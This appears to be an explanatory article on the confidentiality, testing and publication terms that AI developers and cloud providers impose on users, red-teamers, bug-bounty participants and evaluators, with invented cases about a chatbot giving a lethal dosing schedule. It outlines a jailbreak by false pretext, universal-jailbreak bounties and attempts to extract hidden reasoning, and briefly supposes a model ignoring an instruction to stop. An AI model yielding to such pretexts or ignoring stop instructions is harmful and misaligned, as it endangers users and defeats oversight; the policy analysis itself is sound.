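# Confidentiality terms imposed on users and testers of frontier AI products

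## What confidentiality terms are and who agrees to them

Confidentiality terms are the parts of a contract that limit what a person may reveal. Companies that build the most capable AI systems include them in agreements with the people who use or test those systems. Some restrict what a person may say after seeing a system behave dangerously. Companies use these terms to protect trade secrets and to keep details of serious flaws from people who would exploit them. Critics say the terms also let a company decide how much the public learns about the risks of its products.

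The disagreement became public in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked the companies to narrow their secrecy agreements.

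### Models, documents and testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, which is the algorithm trained on data, from the system, which adds software, hardware and an interface. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep either from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out certain answers, or closing accounts based on monitoring. Outside testers sometimes work with a model that has fewer safeguards than the public version, so they can see behaviour that customers would not.

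A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model made during its development. A developer makes many checkpoints before releasing one to the public, and it may keep some models, called internal-only models, for its own use. Until recently, outside testing often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally.

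What testers may disclose can depend on whether they tested a model before or after its release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked AI companies what publication terms applied to outside evaluators. OpenAI answered that evaluators who run their own tests on a released model may publish without its approval, but that results from pre-release testing are under a non-disclosure agreement or need prior approval.

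Much of what the public learns about testing before release comes from the system card, a document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's risks, safeguards and testing. OpenAI told the institute that it shares its summaries with the evaluators before publication but has the final say over what its system cards contain.

Three kinds of contract text recur in this subject. Terms of service are the standard contract that a person accepts, without negotiation, to use a product. A usage policy is the part of those terms that lists permitted and forbidden uses of a model. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal defined information. How much an NDA restricts depends mostly on that definition, which may cover a single technical document or every answer the model gave.

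Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its flaws. Red-teamers may be experts in a field such as medicine or law, academic groups, or specialised firms. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teaming of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, showed that it would sometimes imitate the user's voice when answering. OpenAI used the data to build safeguards against this and described the problem in the model's system card. A bug bounty is a related arrangement in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it.

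A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Evaluators of OpenAI's o3 model included METR, which measured how well the model could act on its own, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming. An embedded evaluator also places staff inside the developer, with access to internal material. OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

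### Four kinds of restraint

These contracts involve four different promises, which forbid different things and are enforced by companies in different ways. People tend to call any of these contracts a gag, which blurs the differences.

A duty of secrecy forbids a person to reveal defined information, whether it reflects well or badly on the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* paid for ways around the model's biological safeguards, and its NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Under that wording, participants could not publish even their failed attempts. If someone breaks such a promise, the company can sue for damages, or compensation for its loss. But the loss from one leaked conversation is hard to measure, so companies also reserve the right to seek an injunction, a court order that forbids further disclosure. Business customers who accept OpenAI's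 Services Agreement acknowledge in advance that damages alone would not be enough.

A duty to obtain approval lets the person publish only after the company has read the text and agreed to it. It can cover material that contains no secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and a company and its evaluator can easily disagree about whether a sentence is accurate. Breach is also easier to prove, because publishing without approval is a breach even if every word was already public. A milder version gives the company a right to request redactions of specified information, while the evaluator keeps control of the rest. Transluce reports accepting such terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

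A ban on testing prevents researchers from making findings, rather than from speaking about them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", but a researcher has to try to bypass a safeguard to learn whether it works. The company can enforce the rule without going to court by suspending or closing the user's account, and the user's remedy is an appeal to the support team. The ban can also discourage publication indirectly, because a researcher who publishes a working method for defeating a safeguard also admits to breaking the terms.

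A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise, so it restricts opinions. It can forbid a person to call a product unsafe even when the supporting facts are public, and a company would enforce it by claiming damages or withholding a benefit that the contract made conditional on silence. Someone bound only by an NDA may still say "I would not let my family use this", provided that the remark reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI's Terms of Use contain no non-disparagement clause, and neither do the excerpts that OpenAI has published from its contracts with outside assessors. The dispute over these documents is therefore about secrecy, approval and testing.

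A company can also punish a critic without relying on any contract term, by not inviting them to test its next model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report because he fears losing later evaluations if it is anything short of glowing. The example is not a recorded case of punishment, but the incentive exists because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, as Reuters notes. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter evidently took it seriously, since they asked for protection against retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering result.

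### Who accepts which terms

The table follows one company, OpenAI, because it has published terms or descriptions of terms for nearly every group. Other developers' terms may differ. People who try unfinished features fall under a clause in OpenAI's *Service terms* on beta and early-access products. The clause disclaims warranties and imposes no secrecy. The table uses the May 2025 version of the business agreement, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such contracts, records a newer version in force since January 2026.

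| Who | Source of the terms | Secrecy | Approval before publishing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | OpenAI, Terms of Use | No duty in the terms themselves | No duty in the terms themselves, but a separate sharing and publication policy applies | No bypassing of safeguards; no automated extraction of output |
| Business customer | OpenAI, Services Agreement | Each side protects the other's confidential information | Written permission for public statements about the relationship or the agreement | No bypassing of safeguards |
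| Preview tester | OpenAI, Service terms | No duty in the beta clause; a private early-access agreement could add one | As for secrecy | Limits of the tester's main agreement |
| Bug-bounty participant | OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | NDA over prompts, answers, findings and communications | No separate rule in the programme summary | OpenAI invites attempts to defeat set biosafety questions |
| Paid red-teamer | OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute | NDA over results from the period before release | Prior approval for those results | OpenAI sets the scope |
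| Third-party evaluator | OpenAI, contract excerpts | NDA, which covers output from unreleased models | Written approval | Evaluators apply their own methods, sometimes to models with fewer safeguards |
| Embedded evaluator | Transluce, pilot terms | No publication of results on internal-only models | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions | OpenAI decides on requests for further access |
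| Government testing institute | OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute | No separate terms given | No separate terms given | Early access to o3 for the US and UK institutes |

The row for paid red-teamers is the least certain because it relies on OpenAI's answer to a question about outside evaluators in general, and an individual's contract may be stricter or looser. OpenAI listed what the government institutes tested (cyber and biological capabilities for the American institute, a wider set for the British one) but did not describe any contract.

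Going down the table, the terms allow more testing but place more limits on disclosure. Public users may say nearly anything but may test very little. Outside evaluators may attack the model in ways for which a subscriber would lose their account, but they must keep quiet or ask before speaking publicly.

### An invented case: dangerous medical instructions

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, without trying to trick it, how to take a new prescription alongside a medicine she already uses. In a confident tone, the chatbot gives her a dosing schedule that could kill her, and it does not suggest that she check with a pharmacist. She notices the mistake, saves the conversation and wants to warn other people.

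If she is an ordinary subscriber, little in her contract prevents her from describing what happened. OpenAI's Terms of Use assign the output to her and contain no secrecy clause, though she would have to follow the separate sharing policy. OpenAI's Service terms also state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That may matter in a dispute over who is responsible for an injury, but it does not stop her from speaking about it.

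She would have trouble proving what she found, because the same model can answer the same question differently on another day, and the company may reply that she met a rare error. To show otherwise, she would have to ask many times. Repeating the question a few times by hand is ordinary use, but a script that asked it a thousand times and collected the answers would fall under the ban on automated extraction. Rewording the question to slip past a medical filter would fall under the ban on bypassing safeguards.

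If she is instead a preview tester who switched on an open beta feature, her position is close to the subscriber's. If the company picked her for a private trial and had her sign an NDA, the saved conversation may itself be confidential, and she can warn only the company. If the company releases the product without fixing the error, subscribers will run into it, and NDAs commonly stop applying to information that becomes public through no fault of the signer. If the company fixes the error first, users are safe from it, but outsiders may never learn that it existed or how close it came to release.

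As a contractor paid to red-team the model before release, she is much better placed to establish the facts. She can ask the question a thousand times if her assignment allows it, and she can also attack the filter, so she may know that the dangerous schedule appears in one conversation out of fifty. Under the terms in OpenAI's published excerpts, she could not release that number without written approval. She might wait until the model is public and ask the question again from her own account. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that evaluators are allowed to publish such tests. But she would be choosing the question because of something she learned on the job, and the excerpts forbid using confidential information for anything except the work itself. Perhaps no company would enforce that restriction over a lethal dosing error, but a contractor who hoped to be hired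 for the next model would still have a reason to ask permission first.

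## Terms of service and what ordinary users may test and report

Contractors must ask before they publish because their contracts require it. The terms that ordinary users accept restrict what they may do with a product far more than what they may say about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid much of the deliberate testing that could show a user how a chatbot fails.

### The rules for individual users

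OpenAI and Anthropic each spread their rules over several documents. OpenAI's main contract with individuals is its Terms of Use of 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026) shows the same text as captured in late October. Users must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November. Individuals who use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, accept its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both individuals and businesses, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists its effective date as 12 November 2026.

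In the table, "reverse engineering" means working out how a product is built by taking it apart or studying how it behaves. "Hidden reasoning" is text that a model produces while working out an answer and that the company does not show to the user in full.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorisation |
| Other safety testing | Forbidden if "unsolicited" | No general ban |
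| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, as is helping others to do it | Forbidden, as is helping others to do it |
| Automated querying | No automated extraction of data or output | No bots or scripts, except with an API key or explicit permission |
| Hidden reasoning | No extraction by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention | No specific rule, though the general bans could apply |
| Competing models | No use of output to develop them | No use of the service to develop them; no training on output without authorisation |
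| Benchmarks | Evaluation and benchmarking allowed within the other limits | No specific rule |
| Secrecy | No duty | No duty |
| Suspension | For a breach, a legal requirement, or possible harm to OpenAI or anyone else | For a suspected violation, with warnings and slower access as milder measures |
| Appeal | To the support team | Through the company's support centre |

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest rule in the table. It appears in a list headed "Protect people", near the bans on terrorism and weapons development, and the policy does not define the term. The ban predates this autumn's dispute over evaluators, since a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in October 2025 contains the same words.

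The current policy also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. If a university group sends a model 500 questions about medicines and counts the dangerous answers, it is running both a benchmark and a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for. The policy doesn't settle whether this is allowed. A cautious reader would conclude that the ban takes precedence, because the permission applies only "within these boundaries". Others could argue that OpenAI cannot have meant to allow benchmarks of everything except safety.

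Anthropic's rule is narrower. It forbids users to bypass guardrails intentionally, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. The university group could put its 500 questions to Claude in plain language without jailbreaking the model, though it would have to use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Anthropic also tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

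### Whether any clause forbids speech

Anthropic's consumer terms, like OpenAI's, contain no non-disparagement clause. Some clauses come closer to one than others.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a rule on what users may report is its *Sharing & publication policy*, which the Terms of Use require them to follow. The policy is old, and its sample acknowledgement for writers still refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020. Users may generally post their prompts and the model's answers on social media if they check each one first, attribute it to themselves or their company, and make clear that it is AI-generated.

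Two other rules could make it harder for users to warn others. Users may not share content that breaks OpenAI's content policy or "that may offend others". On a strict reading, someone who wanted to show that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm would have to describe the answer instead of quoting it. The attribution rule also makes it hard to post anonymously, which a user might prefer if she feared losing her account.

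Yet in the same policy OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses and safety problems, and says it wants "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its products. It asks researchers to report safety issues immediately to its disclosure programme, but does not ask them to delay publication until it has fixed them. This is hard to reconcile with the later ban on unsolicited testing. A researcher who relied on the welcome would be citing an undated page against a policy that OpenAI revised this autumn.

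A more worrying clause in Anthropic's consumer terms bars users from conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". The clause is better read as covering something like running a fraud through the chatbot and embarrassing the company in the process, although read alone it could cover any unflattering post. It belongs to a list of ways in which people may not "access or use" the service, and writing an article about Claude is not a way of using Claude. The clause is less clear when a user asks Claude a question precisely because she hopes to publish a bad answer. Her use is then connected to the reputational harm, and Anthropic makes the first judgement about whether the clause applies.

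OpenAI's Terms of Use similarly allow the company to close an account when someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI", without specifying the kind of harm.

A ban on conduct can also restrict publication directly when it covers helping others. Both companies forbid users to assist anyone in reverse engineering, so an article explaining how to recover part of a model's internal design could itself be a breach, even if its author learned the method from someone else. No comparable term applies to an article reporting that a model gave a wrong medical answer.

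### What business customers may say

Businesses do accept a duty of secrecy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement defines confidential information as material that one side discloses to the other and either labels confidential or should expect the other to recognise as confidential. A version for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, defines the duty in the same way and includes the same ban on publicity. That suggests OpenAI has kept both in its current standard agreement.

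Neither clause stops a customer from publishing an ordinary answer from a released model. The customer owns the output. Anthropic's 2025 terms listed for government buyers are more explicit about secrecy. They class the customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must protect and the customer may reveal.

Unreleased features are a harder case. If OpenAI showed a hospital group an unannounced model and the model recommended a lethal dose during the demonstration, the hospital group might own that output. But it could hardly publish the output without revealing that the model exists. The definition does not mention unreleased products, but it would still cover the model's existence, because the hospital group should have understood that this was secret.

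Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* impose no secrecy on customers who use features openly offered as a beta. They describe pre-release and preview services as temporary and unsuited to serious use, and they cap Anthropic's liability at $1,000. However, Anthropic may require customers to accept additional terms before joining its programmes of restricted access to certain models or capabilities. Those terms could include a secrecy clause, and people outside the programme might not know about it.

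OpenAI's agreement also makes its security audit reports confidential, so a customer who learns of a weakness from one is not allowed to warn others. Despite the ban on public statements about the relationship, a hospital could probably say that a particular model gives dangerous dosing advice. It would be more likely to breach the ban by saying "we used this model on our wards for six months and stopped", which would be more useful to other hospitals.

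The government version shows that a large enough buyer can get better terms. The standard agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer that violates its policies, while the government version allows suspension only when the law requires it or in a security emergency, and only for as long as necessary. The government gained less on secrecy. The agreement acknowledges that agencies are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to request US government records, but an agency must give OpenAI a reasonable chance to object before releasing the company's confidential information.

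### How a ban on testing discourages a report

Suppose a researcher suspects that a slight change of wording defeats a chatbot's medical filter. Testing this breaches the terms of service whether or not the new wording works. If it does work, she publishes the prompts, answers and dates so that others can check her finding.

The company can learn what she did from those same details, and it may be able to match them to her account. It can then close the account because of the test, without objecting to anything in the article. If accused of punishing a critic, it can point to a rule that she admits breaking. Since no court is involved, a judge may never have to decide whether to enforce the rule.

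The company may already know about the test. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse users' content and behaviour for signs of policy violations. Anthropic may keep and review conversations with models that it designates for this purpose, even where it had previously agreed with a business not to retain them. But a company with a very large number of users will leave many breaches alone or never notice them, and a published article gives it the researcher's name and a reason to investigate. OpenAI could still act against a researcher who has run similar tests for months without complaint, because under its terms failing to enforce a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later.

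People who lose their accounts can still speak publicly, and what they have published stays online. Someone who wrote one post about a bad answer may not care much about a ban. The threat matters more to people who study these models for a living, because they need access to check whether the company has fixed the fault and to continue unrelated work. Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by opening another account or using someone else's. Researchers call the result a chilling effect, meaning that people give up useful work because they do not know whether the company will punish them for it. The effect is almost impossible to measure because there is usually no record of tests that people decided not to run.

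Users may also face a financial threat. Anthropic's consumer terms require individual users to indemnify the company, covering its losses and reasonable legal fees, if their breach of the terms or use of the service leads to a claim. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. Anthropic would probably not pursue a private person over a screenshot, but a careful researcher or her university's lawyer would still notice the clause.

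The companies have a real reason for the bans. A request for help in defeating a safeguard looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or from someone who wants to hurt people, and a company that had to prove bad intent before acting would often act too late. Publishing a jailbreak also shows other people how to use it. Both companies allow exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case to approved partners, and Anthropic authorises some users to work with adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. But Anthropic designed those programmes for people whose legitimate work triggers its filters, so someone who only wants to check whether a chatbot gives safe advice about heart medicine would not clearly qualify.

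### The dosing schedule, found and provoked

The woman in the earlier example was not testing anything or bypassing any safeguards when she received the lethal schedule. She may post the conversation under either company's terms, but under OpenAI's she should put her name on the post and say that AI wrote the answer.

Before posting, she sensibly checks whether the chatbot will do it again. She opens a new conversation and types the same question, but this time she knows the answer is wrong and wants to see how often it appears. On a literal reading of OpenAI's policy, this is now unsolicited safety testing. It is hard to imagine OpenAI closing an account over it, and the company would look ridiculous if it did. Still, the rule depends on her purpose, and a post that begins "I tried it ten times" would make that purpose plain. Anthropic's rule does not raise this problem, because repeating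 an honest question does not instruct the chatbot to produce a harmful answer.

If she wants to repeat the test a hundred times, she can pay for an API account, which is covered by the business terms instead of the consumer ones. This avoids both companies' bans on scripts, though OpenAI's separate ban on unsolicited testing still applies. It also weakens her evidence, because the consumer app may add instructions and filters that the API doesn't, so the company could reply that she had tested a different product.

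Both companies would like her to report the answer. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting harmful output and a thumbs-down button beside each response. She might not expect that if she rates the answer, Anthropic will store the conversation, including her list of medicines, and may train its models on it even if she has opted out of training.

A second user has read about the incident and wants to know how easily it happens. He asks the same question and gets a sensible answer with advice to call a pharmacist. He then tells the chatbot that he is a doctor, that the pharmacy is closed and that it must leave out all warnings, and it produces the lethal schedule. If he told the false story to get past a safeguard, he has broken both companies' rules. An honest published account would have to include the story, because readers need to know that he pushed the chatbot to give that answer.

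She showed that an ordinary patient could receive the schedule, which is more alarming than his finding that the safeguard fails under mild pressure. But his finding also matters, because real patients exaggerate and tell chatbots to skip the warnings too. The company could fairly object if he presented his result as equivalent to hers. Yet the terms protect her type of discovery, which depends on luck, far better than his, which others could repeat and build on.

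Anthropic requires businesses to have a qualified person review advice on the dose of a medicine before they pass it on to someone who might rely on it. If a pharmacy's chatbot, built on Claude, sent a wrong dosing schedule straight to a customer, the pharmacy could not report the error without admitting that nobody had reviewed the advice.

### Warnings, suspensions and blocked access

The best-known enforcement cases concern copyright, hidden reasoning and competition between companies. They show how companies respond when users look for something embarrassing or commercially valuable, but none involves anyone who lost an account for reporting dangerous medical advice.

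In late 2023 Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films, and he published examples. Midjourney banned him, then banned another account he opened to continue the work. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described this in a January 2024 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Around the same time Midjourney added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face a permanent ban. That wording is the closest thing to an official reason. Under it, a user who shows that the product copies films counts as the one doing the copying. The order of events suggests that the publicity led to the first ban, but Southen's prompts could also have been the reason.

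In September 2024, OpenAI warned users for trying to uncover the hidden reasoning of its new model, o1, whether or not they published anything. The model reasons at length before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. The warning emails, reported by the technology site *Ars Technica*, referred to attempts to circumvent safeguards and told users to stop or risk losing access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that paid people for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning interfered with his safety research. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly to keep it useful for monitoring the model, and also for reasons of user experience and competitive advantage.

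OpenAI's current policy addresses the subject more openly by naming "protected reasoning", which it places among the rules on training rival models. It explains that a model trained on OpenAI's output can acquire the abilities of OpenAI's models without their safeguards. The policy bans extracting this reasoning through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention, so a user who asks a model how it reached an answer probably does not violate it.

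In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, a news report from that August, describes how each gave the other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. By agreement, each let a competitor do what it forbids its own customers to do. Anthropic then cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken the ban on using Claude to develop competing products. It told *Wired* that it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' systems was standard industry practice. The dispute shows that here too, whether a test is acceptable depends largely on its purpose, because an engineer at a rival company can use the same test to check a model's safety and to learn how to beat it.

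The following January, Anthropic blocked unofficial programs that presented themselves as Claude Code, its coding tool, according to *Anthropic ToS changes 2025* on the independent blog AI Hackers. Anthropic's Usage Policy now forbids services that misrepresent which program is being used or that route requests through consumer subscriptions. This was a commercial measure unrelated to critics. It could still affect small research groups, which might otherwise run many test questions for a flat monthly fee but must pay for each one through the API.

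## Agreements signed by individual testers

People who want to try a model before its release, or who want permission to attack one, usually agree to terms beyond the public ones. Most agree to keep what they see confidential, sometimes indefinitely.

### Preview terms at the cloud companies

Many businesses reach AI models through a cloud provider rather than the developer, so the provider's preview terms apply to them. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have an especially broad clause on "Test Observations", meaning what a customer tells AWS about how a preview performs and what it can do (AWS, 2026). AWS owns these observations, and the customer may use them only for its own internal evaluation. The observations and "any other information" about the preview, including its existence, are AWS's confidential information.

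Suppose a hospital testing such a preview had received the lethal dosing schedule from the earlier example. AWS would own the observation once the hospital reported the mistake. Even if the hospital didn't report it, it couldn't warn others, because "any other information" would still cover what it had seen.

Customers can presumably mention a preview that AWS advertises, although the clause, read literally, forbids even that. AWS can hardly want such a ban, and the clause uses the definition of confidential information in AWS's main customer agreement. Such definitions normally exclude anything already public. This usual exception wouldn't help the hospital, because a fault that nobody has yet described is not public.

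AWS's terms are far less restrictive for finished products. Customers may benchmark them and publish the results if they include everything a reader needs to repeat the test. This requirement is good scientific practice for most tests, but it would mean publishing the prompt used in a successful jailbreak.

Google's Cloud Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, last modified in January 2023, treats information as confidential if one side discloses it to the other and either marks it as confidential or discloses it in circumstances that make its confidentiality obvious. The agreement's two examples are the customer's test data and feedback. Because the customer discloses both, the natural reading is that Google must protect them, which is almost the reverse of AWS's rule. Still, a tester shown an unannounced Google product could hardly describe a fault in it without revealing that the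 product exists.

SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the company behind the Grok chatbot, addresses the confidentiality of betas in one sentence of its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses: "Non-public Beta Offerings constitute SpaceXSI Confidential Information". This sentence does not cover public betas. The contract also gives customers ownership of whatever the "Services" produce, but it says that betas are not part of the Services. A customer who wanted to publish a beta's dangerous answer therefore might not clearly own that answer.

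The contracts also differ on how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. SpaceXSI's duty runs for five years after the contract ends, and longer for trade secrets, so the five years do not begin while a customer keeps renewing. Google's pre-release agreement stops applying to a product once Google releases it generally, and the customer's ordinary cloud agreement takes over. AWS ends access to the preview upon general release, but its preview terms do not lift confidentiality from what the customer observed during the preview. The customer could repeat the test on the released version and publish that result, though the new test would miss any fault that AWS had fixed in the meantime.

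Unlike these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic impose no secrecy in their public beta clauses. But Anthropic requires customers who use its models through a cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, to comply with their agreements with the marketplace's owner. A business could therefore have to keep information about a preview feature confidential if it bought the feature from Amazon, but not if it bought the same feature from Anthropic.

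### Embargoes and the Sora protest

Journalists and other reviewers who receive a product early often accept an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set time. After that, they can criticize the product freely. Until then, a reviewer who finds something alarming can report it only to the company, which also decides whom to invite next time.

In November 2024 a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, published an open letter complaining that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They also objected to testing the product without pay for a company worth about $150 billion, and said the programme seemed to serve publicity more than art. Alongside the letter they put up a web page that let anyone make videos with their early access. OpenAI cut off access for all early testers within about three hours.

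OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. Both accounts can be true if every video from an unreleased model counts as a confidential detail, because artists would then need approval to share any of them.

The rule, as the artists described it, made no exception for reporting a dangerous flaw, though none of them was trying to report one. An artist who found that Sora would make convincing footage of a real person committing a crime would have needed OpenAI's permission to show it. The problem did not last long for most of them, because OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers in December.

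### Models released only to partners

Limits on what early testers may say became more important in 2026, because developers began giving some of their strongest models only to selected organisations. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security flaws in software before attackers could exploit them.

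Partners at first had to keep what they found inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". Instead, the agreements under which partners received the model contained confidentiality protections. The choice of document would have made little difference to a security engineer who wanted to warn another company.

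Anthropic said that the partners had asked for these protections. That is plausible, because a bank that admits to finding hundreds of security flaws in its systems invites people to look for them, and some partners feared that attackers would target them just for taking part. But a partner's wish to keep its own flaws private doesn't explain why it should be unable to reveal them when it wants to. A clause that bound only Anthropic and the other partners would have addressed the concern.

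In May Anthropic changed the rule so that partners may generally say they belong to Glasswing. They may also share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion, and Babu's list of permitted recipients includes security teams, regulators, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which means leaving time for a fix before publishing details that attackers could use.

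Quartz connects the change with pressure from lawmakers, and quotes a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. But Gottheimer sent the letter on Monday 18 May, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rule the week before, so the letter could not have caused the change. Earlier criticism may have played a part, and so may competition. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* notes that OpenAI had just announced Daybreak, a similar programme in which anyone could request a scan of their code through a form.

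Almost all of this discussion concerned flaws that Mythos found in other people's software. A partner might also discover a flaw in Mythos itself, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. The title of ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* could suggest that the new permission covers such a discovery, and the word "findings" is broad enough to include it. But Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of helping companies triage vulnerabilities, and a partner with cautious lawyers would probably ask before publishing anything about the model's misbehavior.

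Partners have described some of what the model can do. Gizmodo reports on a post by Cloudflare's chief security officer, who wrote that Mythos could combine several minor bugs, of the sort that usually sit in a backlog, into one serious attack. The post is useful information about a model the public could not use, but it is also flattering to Anthropic, so it is little evidence of how the company would treat an embarrassing report.

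At least one Glasswing partner, Amazon, has reported a weakness in Anthropic's models to a government. Masnick and Gellis report in *Mythos stories* that in June the Trump administration placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told it about a jailbreak. Anthropic then shut down access to both. However, Fable 5 was open to the public, so Amazon may have found the jailbreak without confidential access. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and a small partner that feared losing its access might have acted differently.

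Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was admitting about 150 more organisations and reported that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found so far. In an earlier update, Anthropic had said it could not yet fully describe its partners' findings without endangering people who used the unpatched software. Outsiders saw only selected examples and totals compiled by Anthropic.

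AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was likewise withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that a very limited group of testers concerned with cyber defence would get the model first, followed by subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan once Google judged it robust enough. If those testers signed Google's standard pre-release agreement, they had to keep secret anything that was obviously confidential. But that agreement lets Google attach special terms to any product, and these override the standard ones.

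### Bug bounties

OpenAI wants participants in its biology bounties to find faults, but the bounties have some of the tightest confidentiality wording that any AI company has published. The NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers even findings and communications, and it repeats the wording of a bounty opened in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The 2025 bounty also required participants' collaborators to sign.

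To win the $25,000 prize for GPT-5.5, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five dangerous biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep such a prompt secret. The NDA also covers failed attempts, which OpenAI has less reason to keep secret because three months of failure would suggest that the safeguard works.

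Jailbreaks written for one model sometimes work on others, so someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 might reasonably want to warn Anthropic or Google to check their own models. The published wording of the NDA covers "findings", so this warning would breach it unless OpenAI agreed.

None of the published rules sets an end date for the duty of confidentiality. The early bounties had closing dates for testing, which could have been a natural time for OpenAI to release testers from that duty. But in July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and said that it would cover GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI would have a reason to keep an old finding secret if the method still worked on the newest model.

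heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes another OpenAI bounty, launched a month before the biology programme, which anyone could join and which rewarded people for getting ChatGPT to reveal sensitive user data. This appears to be the Safety Bug Bounty. According to Gend's guide, *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope for that programme, particularly when they have no clear effect on safety. A person who can defeat the biological safeguards is therefore likely to end up in the private programme, under its NDA.

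When Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the feedback button in the product. Someone who jailbreaks Gemini therefore gets no money from this programme and has no bounty agreement to sign. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only programme announced in August 2024. Participants were to test a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so a confidentiality requirement would have been unsurprising.

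Under Microsoft's general bounty terms, as they stood in 2025, participants had to keep a fault secret until Microsoft fixed it, even without signing a separate NDA. They could then describe the research in outline, and 30 days later they could publish the details that would help an attacker. This resembles the ordinary practice for software flaws. It would be harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a developer can block one wording and leave many close variants working, and people may disagree about whether that counts as a fix. An outer time limit, such as a year, would avoid that disagreement, but OpenAI's published rules do not contain one.

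### Red-teamers under contract

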